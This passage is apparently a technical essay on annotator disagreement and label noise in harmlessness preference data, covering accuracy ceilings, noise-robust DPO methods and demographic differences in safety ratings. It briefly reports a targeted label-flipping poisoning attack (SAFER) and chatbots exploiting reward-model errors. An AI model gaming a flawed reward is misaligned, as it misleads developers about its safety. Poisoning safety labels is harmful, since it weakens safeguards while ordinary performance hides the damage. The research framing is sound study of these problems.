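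The same test would be hard to pass on harmlessness data. With 61% agreement, the upper limit for annotators is √0.609, or 78%. That level of agreement would result if every annotator had a 73.4% chance of being right on each pair. A model that always chose the right answer would then match the majority of three annotators on 82.5% of pairs, so a model could pass, but only if it were close to perfect.

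The condition behind the lower limit is a bigger problem for harm. It is plausible when errors in the combined labels are accidental. But if most annotators share a mistake, a model trained on their choices will probably learn it and be wrong on the same items as the majority. Xu and colleagues confirmed the condition in two tests where people and models identified the most common colour or shape in an image. They trained those models on computer-generated images, so the result doesn't show that the condition holds for a model trained on fallible human labels. They recommend checking the condition on a small set of correct labels, which requires someone to know which labels are correct.

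### Anthropic's preference model

In a 2022 Anthropic study by Bai and colleagues, which used data that includes harm, the researchers agreed with crowdworkers on about 63% of 320 pairs. The researchers report that their largest preference model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with them slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model agreed most with the crowdworkers, as one would expect from its training.

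A model trained on one group's choices can predict another group's choices better than members of the first group do. Suppose 70% of crowdworkers and 80% of researchers consider the note less harmful than the sandwich. A random crowdworker agrees with a random researcher 62% of the time. A model that has learned the crowdworkers' majority choice always picks the note, so it agrees with a random researcher 80% of the time. This advantage disappears on pairs where the two groups lean in opposite directions.

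The comparison is suggestive at best. A slight difference on 320 pairs could easily be due to chance, and the pairs mix helpfulness with harmlessness and may have been unusually hard. The 75.5% limit also doesn't strictly apply, because researchers and crowdworkers aren't interchangeable. The limit on predicting researchers' choices would depend on how often the researchers agree with each other.

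The model had a larger lead over humans on a separate, earlier Anthropic test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It picked the better response in 86% of comparisons, while another research group had reported a mean human score of 75%.

The model's most confident mistakes on that test were all failures of honesty. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing and suggested a search engine. The other gave a fluent explanation that got the number of electors wrong, and the model strongly preferred it. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. They also point out that a person wrote the misleading answer, so it may have differed from anything in the training data. If the crowdworkers' habits contributed, averaging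 over many people wouldn't remove the mistake.

### Why the BeaverTails models exceed the bound

BeaverTails seems to offer a direct test on harm. Ji and colleagues trained a cost model on harmlessness comparisons, and it predicted 74.4% of the held-out ones correctly. Crowdworkers agreed on 60.9% of such comparisons, so the model did far better than a second crowdworker would have. But at 60.9% agreement, the highest accuracy any model could reach is 73.4%, and the cost model exceeded that.

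The formula gives a limit for the other two kinds of judgement in the dataset too. It can also be turned around to show the lowest agreement rate that would allow the model's score:

| Judgement | Crowdworkers' agreement | Highest possible ceiling | Model's accuracy | Agreement needed for that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this response safe or unsafe? | 81.7% | 89.8% | 95.6% | 91.6% |
| Which response is more helpful? | 62.4% | 74.9% | 78.1% | 65.8% |
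| Which response is less harmful? | 60.9% | 73.4% | 74.4% | 61.9% |

Chance could explain the result for harmlessness. The test set contained about 3,000 comparisons, so the accuracy has a margin of error of at least 1.6 percentage points either way. The other two gaps are too large to be due to chance. A model can beat a correctly calculated ceiling only by luck, so either the agreement rates and the accuracies must come from different labels, or the models must have had information that the derivation assumes they lacked.

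The figures come from different releases of the dataset. Ji and colleagues trained and tested their models on the first release, which has about 30,000 responses, but measured agreement on the later one. Nobody can calculate agreement for the first release because only one crowdworker labeled each response. If the first release's labels were more consistent than the later one's, the true ceilings would be higher.

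The rule that safe responses must rank above unsafe ones further complicates the harmlessness comparison. When only one response in a pair is safe, the safety labels determine the ranking. The cost model was also trained on those labels, so it could get many of these pairs right without distinguishing finer degrees of harm. In the later release, the rule may also have forced crowdworkers who saw different safety labels to disagree. For that reason alone, 60.9% could be too low for the first release.

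The rule can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't apply to helpfulness, where the model exceeded the limit by more. A third possibility is that information leaked from the test set into training. The first release has almost exactly as many comparisons as responses, as happens when crowdworkers rank responses in groups of three. The researchers held out a tenth of the data for testing. If they chose individual comparisons at random rather than whole prompts, most responses in the test set also appeared in training, along with their safety labels and the same crowdworker's other rankings. Someone who ranked A above B and B above C must have ranked A above C, so a model that had memorised the first two choices could infer the third.

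The BeaverTails result makes it likely that a model can predict a crowdworker's harmlessness choices better than another crowdworker can. The cost model's accuracy is more than 13 points above the agreement rate, and agreement in the first release would have had to be at least 74% to erase that lead. The result doesn't show that the bound is wrong or that the cost model reached its ceiling.

### Ratings on a scale

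There is also a limit to how well a model can match annotators who rate harm on a scale. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked it out in 1904. Suppose each rating is a true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average rating that the whole population of annotators would give. The reliability of the ratings, r, is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. It equals the correlation between two annotators' ratings if their errors are independent and equally large.

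Random error weakens every correlation with the ratings. Spearman's attenuation formula describes by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. A model that always gives the same response the same score has a reliability of 1. Its correlation with a single annotator's ratings can therefore be no higher than √r, where r is the reliability of those ratings, even if the model predicts the true scores perfectly. If r is 0.27, the limit is about 0.52.

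A model that correlates at 0.40 with single ratings may be much better than it appears. Dividing 0.40 by 0.52 gives an estimated correlation of 0.77 with the true scores. The correction is sensitive to errors in the reliability estimate, r, and an estimate that is too low can produce an impossible correlation above 1. The correction also can't detect a bias that annotators share, because the "true" scores are average ratings that include that bias.

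The upper limit on a model's accuracy at predicting choices between two responses is another form of Spearman's formula. If two annotators agree at rate A, their choices correlate at 2A − 1, and the limit depends on the square root of that correlation. The actual ceiling can be lower than the formula suggests because a model must pick one response even when the two are close.

Averaging several annotators' ratings raises the limit on how well a model can predict them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a reliability of 0.57 for one annotator's grade and 0.80 for a panel's average, so a model could correlate with a single grade at up to 0.75 and with the panel's average at up to 0.89. The same model would therefore seem to improve if researchers switched from single grades to panel averages.

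Some researchers estimate the limit by comparing single annotators with the group's combined judgement. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2024), which tested language models as evaluators on 20 tasks, randomly picked one annotator's response to each item and measured how well these responses matched the combined ones. It repeated this 1,000 times and used the average as an upper bound for models, but warned that a model might exceed the bound because it was only an estimate.

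A model can exceed this kind of bound even if the estimate is exact, because the method measures how well a typical annotator matches the group rather than how well a model could. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. A single annotator matches the majority 84% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. A model that is always right matches the majority 89.6% of the time.

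Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) found a large gap of this kind between a model and individual people. *HumanAgencyBench* tested whether chatbots support their users' control over their own lives, for example by correcting misinformation or by not posing as a romantic partner. OpenAI's model o3 scored the responses by deducting points for specific faults. To check its scores, the researchers had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 people per response.

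Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, compared with 0.320 between one person and the average of the others. The comparison slightly favours o3, because the average it was compared with included one more person and was therefore a little more reliable, but this advantage is far too small to explain the gap.

If alpha can be treated roughly as a correlation here, Spearman's formula implies that a single person's scores had a reliability of about 0.20, and that a perfect model's scores could have had a correlation of about 0.75 with the average. By that estimate, o3 was much closer to the average than a typical crowdworker was, but still had room to improve.

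Unlike a reward model, o3 hadn't been trained on these crowdworkers' judgements. It worked from written scoring criteria, and the researchers made the crowdworkers' materials as similar as they could. Sturgeon and colleagues tended to agree with o3 in the cases they examined where it and the crowdworkers disagreed, and suggested that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. This is weak evidence that o3 was right, since the researchers had written the criteria it was applying. They don't treat the crowdworkers' average as the truth either, so a high alpha with that average shows that o3 can predict people's collective judgement, but not whether that judgement is correct.

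## What can a model learn from labels that contain random errors?

A model can learn which responses are less harmful even if many of its labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels. The main drawback is that the model needs more data. If random errors explained the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported, a model would need nearly four times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. Random errors also shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, so a grave harm can score only slightly worse than a mild one, and more data doesn't correct this.

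### Test scores and true accuracy

Suppose one response in every pair really is less harmful, and each label has the same probability e of naming the wrong one. A model that is right about a share a of the pairs matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its test score is

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

At 63% agreement, each label has a 24.5% chance of being wrong, so a model that judged every pair correctly would score 75.5%. A model that scores 70% judges about 89% of the pairs correctly, and one that scores 60% judges about 70% correctly. A 10-point difference in test score therefore corresponds to a difference of nearly 20 points in true accuracy. This conversion assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. A model that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes scores higher than its true accuracy would predict.

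### How many more pairs a model needs

If several annotators judged the same pair, a majority vote would remove most of the errors. When each annotator is right 75.5% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time with three annotators, 90% with five and 97% with eleven. Many datasets have only one label per pair, but a reward model can pool the labels of similar pairs. If hundreds of pairs compare a polite refusal with instructions for poisoning someone, annotators will prefer the refusal in about three quarters of them.

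Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general version of this. Their learner chooses from a finite list of rules, one of which is correct, and each label flips independently with a probability e below one half. A rule that is wrong about a share d of the examples disagrees with the labels at a rate of e + d(1 − 2e). The correct rule has the lowest rate, e, so with enough examples the rule with the fewest disagreements is almost certainly close to correct. The learner doesn't need to know e in advance, because it can estimate e from the lowest disagreement rate among the rules.

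Random errors also increase the number of labels needed to tell the correct rule from a wrong one. With 24.5% errors, a rule that is wrong about 10% of pairs disagrees with 29.6% of the labels, compared with 24.5% for the correct rule. The difference is 5.1 points, instead of 10 with perfect labels. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels. In general, for an error rate e, the number of pairs needed grows roughly by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived the same factor for a corrected form of DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs.

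For a forced choice with the responses in random order, this factor is simply 1/κ, because kappa is then (1 − 2e)².

| Error rate | Observed agreement | Kappa | Pairs needed, as a multiple of perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 24.5% | 63% | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 100 |

If the 63% figure applied to Anthropic's 44,000 harmlessness pairs, they would be worth about 11,000 pairs with perfect labels.

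That loss may be acceptable. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from four datasets. The safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF gained most from extra data, but even there each doubling raised accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.7% on average. Losing three quarters of the data would undo two doublings, lowering accuracy by perhaps 5 to 9%. The choice of pairs can matter more than their number. In the same study, reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better on a benchmark's safety questions than those trained on 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's data.

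### Unequal error rates

Annotators who judge single responses as safe or harmful may miss harm more often than they raise false alarms. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that a model can still learn if the two error rates add up to less than 1. On artificial data, their methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

An uncorrected model, however, learns the wrong threshold. Suppose annotators miss 40% of harmful responses and never flag a safe one. A response with a 70% chance of being harmful then gets the label "harmful" only 42% of the time, so the model classifies it as safe. The model flags a response only when the true probability of harm is above 83%. Natarajan and colleagues correct this by weighting the two labels differently. In this example, a "harmful" label should count 2.3 times as much as a "safe" one.

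Unequal error rates on preference pairs have the same effect as equal ones, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves this result.

### Why score gaps shrink

Random errors pull every preference probability towards one half. If a perfect set of labels would favour the first response with probability p, labels with errors favour it with probability

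(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If a fraction e of labels are flipped at random, the probability that a label favors the better response can never exceed 1 − e, however clear the difference between the two responses. The score gap that best fits the labels on a pair is therefore at most ln((1 − e)/e), which is about 1.1 when e is 0.245.

| True score gap | Learned gap with 10% errors | Learned gap with 24.5% errors |
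|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.12 |

Suppose that asking the flatmate to stop should score 4 points above putting chilli sauce in his sandwich and 8 points above putting rat poison in it. A reward model trained on these two comparisons, with 24.5% of the labels wrong, learns gaps of 1.08 and 1.12 instead. It still ranks the three options correctly, but it scores the poison only 0.04 points below the chilli sauce, when the difference should be 4. If the developer then adds a helpfulness score, either harmful option would outscore asking him to stop if it were rated 1.2 points more helpful.

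Other comparisons can restore some of the difference. If annotators also compare the chilli with the poison, as often as they compare each with the harmless response, the best-fitting scores are 0.76 points below the harmless response for the chilli and 1.52 points below it for the poison. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, and many prompts have only two responses.

The shrinkage is an error only if the minority labels are mistakes rather than sincere preferences.

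### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues tested these predictions by flipping 30% of the labels in each of four datasets and training four reward models on each dataset. The models kept 79% to 95% of the accuracy they reached without the flips, and Shen and colleagues described all four datasets as extremely noise invariant.

That description is too generous, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that starts at 70% accuracy would score 66.5% if it kept 95% of that accuracy, but only about 55% if it kept 79%. The 79% result came from the base version of Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models kept 85 to 94%.

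The more labels Shen and colleagues flipped, the closer the predicted probabilities moved to one half, as the formula implies. The probabilities moved faster for Anthropic's data than for two of the other three datasets, which the researchers interpret as a sign that Anthropic's labels already contained more errors.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the score gaps directly, using all of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% flipped. The average score gap fell much faster. Wu estimates that flipping 16% of the labels halves the gap for DeBERTa and flipping 33% halves it for Gemma.

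According to the formula, small score gaps should halve when 25% of the labels are flipped, and large gaps should halve when fewer are flipped. DeBERTa's gaps fit that prediction, but Gemma's shrank less than expected. Gemma may have needed more than one pass over the data to reach the best-fitting scores, even on the original labels.

Many verdicts changed even though accuracy stayed nearly the same. When 10% of labels were flipped, DeBERTa's preferred response differed from that of the model trained on the original labels in 11% of test pairs. When 30% were flipped, it differed in 20%. DeBERTa also relied more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were flipped.

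To see how this would affect a chatbot, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The more labels Wu had flipped, the smaller the improvement over a random pick, and at 50% there was none. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with 50% of labels flipped, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

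### When more labels do not help

A model can still learn if some pairs have higher error rates than others, as long as every rate is below one half. If a pair's error rate is above one half, most of its labels are wrong, and more labels make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

This can happen even when most labels are right overall. In an example adapted from Angluin and Laird, all the responses in a set are harmful, but 10% use coded language. Annotators misjudge the coded responses 60% of the time and the rest 48% of the time. The correct rule, which calls every response harmful, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls the coded responses safe disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner chooses it.

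The chance of a real error probably varies between pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are noisy. If those errors were uniformly random, no model could score above 61% on the dataset, but Wu's DeBERTa did, even after extra label flips. Either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern that models can learn.

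Wu also tested how much it matters which pairs are mislabeled, by flipping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. DeBERTa changed its verdict on 40% of test pairs after the flips on close pairs, but on only 23% after the flips on clear ones. The result for clear pairs is puzzling, because flipping all their labels should have taught the model the opposite of the truth. Still, the experiment shows that the overall error rate isn't enough to predict the damage.

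Label errors are a particular risk for rare harms because there are few labels to average. If a dataset has five pairs about a rare harm and 24.5% of labels are wrong, there is a 10% chance that most of the five are wrong. *SAFER* (2025) found that flipping at most 5% of a dataset's labels, chosen for their relevance to safety, could substantially reduce a reward model's safety performance while largely preserving its chat performance.

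The averaging also fails when the model memorises the labels, because it then fits each wrong label separately. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that the next stage of training amplifies such errors, because the chatbot learns to exploit them. Training for a single pass over the data, as Touvron and colleagues did, reduces the risk of memorisation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends soft labels, which replace a label of 1 with a number such as 0.9. The loss then can't reach zero, and widening the gap between two responses' scores beyond a certain point doesn't lower it.

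### Losses that correct for errors

Soft labels limit memorisation, but they further shrink the gap the model learns between the two responses. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses soft labels by treating each label as correct with probability 1 − e. If 24.5% of the labels are wrong and the developer sets e to match, the largest possible gap falls from 1.13 to 0.53.

Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) adapts a correction by Natarajan and colleagues that subtracts the average effect of the errors. If L is the usual loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

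((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e)

When the sarcastic note scores 2 points above the chilli sandwich, the usual loss is 0.13 if the label marks the note as less harmful and 2.13 if it marks the sandwich as less harmful. With an error rate e of 0.245, the corrected losses are −0.83 and 3.09. If the note really is less harmful, 75.5% of labels are correct and the corrected loss averages 0.13, the same as the usual loss for a correct label.

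On average, the correction removes the shrinkage, but the model still needs the extra data. The two losses are now 3.9 apart instead of 2, so each label, right or wrong, has more influence. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, which encourages memorisation. The developer must also choose e. If errors are uniform, the developer can calculate it from kappa as e = (1 − √κ)/2. Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning it on held-out data.

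The researchers tested rDPO by training a small language model to write positive film reviews from preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier, which had also supplied the true preferences, gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 after ordinary DPO, 0.83 after cDPO and 0.99 after rDPO. Ordinary DPO trained on the original labels also scored 0.99. But this was an easy test of the correction, because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed the pairs with the closest scores.

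Newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) begins with ordinary DPO and then compares each label with the model's own preference. If the two match, it mostly reinforces the label. If they conflict strongly, it leans towards the opposite label, and if the model has no clear preference, it treats the pair more like a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label counts fully, at one half it has no effect, and at 0 the model learns the opposite label. Labels that match the model's preference keep a weight of 1.

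Luo and colleagues compared both methods with the older ones on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general response quality. A separate reward model judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels:

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, with the true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
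| rDPO, with the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Flipping labels clearly hurt ordinary DPO, and cDPO did even worse, as its extra shrinkage would suggest. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues' method) beat the model trained on the original labels at every flip rate.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO succeeded even though neither singled out most of the flipped labels. When 20% of labels were flipped, PLC-DPO applied 20% of its correction to flipped pairs, the same share as if it had chosen pairs at random. RW-DPO was more selective, but it lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the others. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped no labels. The methods may have corrected errors already in the data, or their more cautious updates may help for other reasons.

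When each pair has only one label, there is a limit to how accurately any method can detect wrong labels. Luo and colleagues calculate this limit for the ideal case in which the true score gap, d, is known and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible guess about whether the label is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where e is the base of natural logarithms. This probability is 12% for a gap of 2 points and 50% for a tie. For a dataset the size of Anthropic's 44,000 harmlessness pairs, their guarantee of finding every flipped label would apply only if every pair had a gap of more than 10 points.

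There is less evidence about harm. In Cho and colleagues' own tests, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next best method. But on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it won 46% of comparisons with one model, 50% with another and 65% with the largest. The main tests used models trained on UltraFeedback, so they don't show how well the method corrects labels about harm. A method that favours the model's preference over the annotator's could also reverse correct labels about a rare harm that the model hasn't yet learned to recognise.

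Luo and colleagues' simulations separate errors in the size of the score gaps from errors in the direction of the preference, which determines how a model orders responses. When labels were flipped at random, ordinary DPO's total error was 0.63, and RW-DPO reduced it to 0.38. But the angle between the learned and true directions barely changed, from 0.383 to 0.378 radians, so RW-DPO mostly corrected the shrinkage of the score gaps.

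The researchers also made the flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as when annotators misjudge responses written in a particular style. The angle was then 0.59 radians for ordinary DPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO, the best of the corrections, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on perfect labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method meant to handle such errors by estimating a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. Luo and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee holds only if its model of where annotators make errors is correct.

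## What if annotators disagree because their standards of harm differ?

Collecting more labels captures the mix of standards among the annotators more precisely but doesn't settle their disagreement, so a developer who hires different people may get a different model. Researchers have found differing standards in safety ratings, both between demographic groups and between individual experts. But annotators also contradict themselves, and few datasets include the repeat judgements needed to measure how often.

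### The model learns the annotators' mix of standards

Suppose 60% of annotators always consider physical harm worse than humiliation, and 40% always consider humiliation worse. About 60% of labels for the flatmate pair will then favour the note over the sandwich, however many the developer collects.

More generally, suppose a share w of annotators hold one standard and would pick the first response with probability p₁, while the rest would pick it with probability p₂. The annotator split is then

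q = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

A model trained on these labels learns q, which depends on whom the developer recruits. If the developer switches annotator suppliers and w falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the same training procedure produces a reward model that scores the sandwich higher.

The same 60% split would appear if every annotator considered the note less harmful but 40% of labels were random mistakes. Two annotators would agree 52% of the time in either case. A loss that corrects for random errors, such as the one Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, would treat all the minority's labels as mistakes and train the model as if everyone preferred the note. This is appropriate if the minority clicked the wrong button, but if they meant their answers, the correction discards the views of two in five annotators.

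### Patterned errors can inflate test scores

Computational linguists have long treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof of good labels, and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta used simulations to show that neither threshold is safe. They created 3,000 artificial items, each with one feature and one true label, and had a simulated coder label them with some errors. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the coder's labels, then tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the coder's labels and the true ones. Real projects can usually test only against the coder's labels.

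When the coder made random errors, the network scored higher on the true labels than on the coder's, as expected. When the coder instead overused the rarest of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and below a certain kappa it scored higher on the coder's labels than on the true ones. That threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the true label very well. For weaker relationships, it fell within the range researchers consider tolerable, and for the weakest it could be above 0.8.

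In a simplified version, the five labels are equally common, the feature is unrelated to the correct label, and each coder replaces the correct label with label 5 in 15% of cases. Two such coders have a kappa of 0.74. Label 5 makes up 32% of their labels, so a network that always predicts it matches 32% of the coders' labels but only 20% of the true ones. Harm annotators could create a similar pattern if they often marked responses unsafe for mentioning drugs.

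Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for patterns by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern, though finding no link doesn't prove that the disagreement is random. The check can't work for preference pairs or safe/unsafe labels, because with only two options, disagreeing labels are always opposites. For these, researchers have to look for a link between the disagreements and something else, such as the topic of the conversation or the annotator's background.

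### Safety ratings from 104 people

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings that make such a comparison possible. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, balancing the pool by race, gender and age, and had each of them rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 called conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33%, and were unsure the other 6%.

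A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. Under this rule, even a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to only 2% of the questions, independently each time, would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation that Black and White raters judged very differently. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters. Differences by age and gender were smaller, at 67% of the oldest group against 55% of the youngest, and 61% of women against 55% of men.

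At these rates, the majority verdict depends on who is recruited. An all-White pool would not call the conversation unsafe, but a pool with equal numbers of Black and White raters would, with 53% of raters in favor. With only 23 Black and 25 White raters, the 34-point difference has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation to illustrate their argument, so it isn't typical of the 350.

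Average differences were more modest. Homan and colleagues analysed about 100,000 ratings of these conversations and 990 others by 252 people in the United States and India. Neither race alone nor gender alone made much clear difference once they held other characteristics constant, but some combinations of the two mattered more. They estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe (the figure probably refers to odds), while South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. The effect of age is unclear, because they report fewer safe ratings from older raters in the text but fewer unsafe ones in a figure caption.

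The rater's race, gender, age and education, together with the phase of data collection, accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings. Demographics alone must account for less, because the largest differences were between phases, which used different raters and partly different conversations. Letting race interact with the other characteristics raised the total only from 28.1% to 29.7%.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the group differences in the 350 conversations could be due to chance. They divided the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 suggests a shared perspective. They then shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times to see how often random groups produced results as extreme as the real ones. Some groups differed significantly. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson,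 2024) reports that White men were more likely to call conversations safe, while Latino and multiracial raters called more of them unsafe.

Even so, a person's race and gender are a poor guide to their ratings. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each rater's ratings correlated with GPT-4's. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the ten groups defined by race and gender. Members of some groups differed from each other more than raters in general did. If a developer balanced the pool by race and gender, much of the variety in standards would still depend on which individuals happened to be recruited.

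In DICES, the clearest sign of different standards is the gap between the crowd and Google's safety experts. The expert label contradicted the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. Experts rated 30% of conversations unsafe that the crowd rated safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%. With about 100 ratings per conversation, random errors rarely change the majority unless opinion is close to even, so the experts apparently applied a stricter standard, and more ratings of the same kind would do little to close the gap.

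Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences in belief from mistakes, poor task design and unclear conversations.

### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Experts don't necessarily share a standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. After practising with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy, and whether the response was clear about the limits of AI.

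A single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.27, which means that real differences between responses accounted for about 27% of the variation. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to 0.53. The 0.27 overstates agreement because it pools all eight factors, and psychiatrists can agree that models score better on some factors than on others without agreeing about any particular response. The average reliability for individual factors was 0.21.

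Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist (A) scored higher than another (C) in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. The largest gap was on clarity about AI's limits, where A averaged 3.8 and C averaged 2.1. In interviews, C described giving high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. If A gives such a response a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which neither thinks is right.

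Jafari and colleagues trace the ratings to three clinical outlooks. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B asked whether the response would encourage someone to seek help, and C emphasised the user's cultural context. The interviews make this plausible, but only one rater represented each outlook, so the study can't show whether the ratings reflect a school of thought or one person's habits.

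Some of the statistics are also weaker evidence than they appear. On clarity about AI's limits, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which the paper takes to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha even without that pattern. The paper also points out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

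Whether C can be interpreted as the strictest rater depends on the direction of the harm scales, which the paper describes in two conflicting ways. It first says that 5 was the best score on every factor, then that higher harm scores meant more harm. C's average score for severity of harm was 4.73, which means C considered the responses very safe but inadequate in other ways if 5 was best, or extremely dangerous if higher scores meant more harm.

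The psychiatrists tended to disagree more when the stakes were higher. Their scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The figure for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations was also 0.60, marginally higher than for suicide before rounding, although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

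No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the 73% of variation that didn't come from the responses includes both lasting differences in outlook and scores that the same psychiatrist might have changed the next day.

### Separating opinion from inconsistency

Repeat judgements make it possible to estimate how much disagreement comes from people contradicting themselves. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Suppose each answer has a probability p of departing from the primary label. The annotator then gives two different answers to the same yes-or-no question with probability

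r = 2p(1 − p)

A researcher can measure r by showing people some items twice, then solve for p:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If a share q of the observed labels are "toxic", the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is (q − p)/(1 − 2p), with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a Google dataset of 1.8 million online comments, which contains about 100,000 repeat labels. On comments where 55 to 60% of labels agreed on one answer, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p was 0.18. If 60% of the labels on such a comment say "toxic", about 65% of people have "toxic" as their primary label. Two annotators would disagree about the comment 48% of the time, and 45% of the time if everyone always gave their primary label, so almost all of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion. But on a comment with a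 90–10 split, a p of 0.1 would be enough to explain all of the disagreement.

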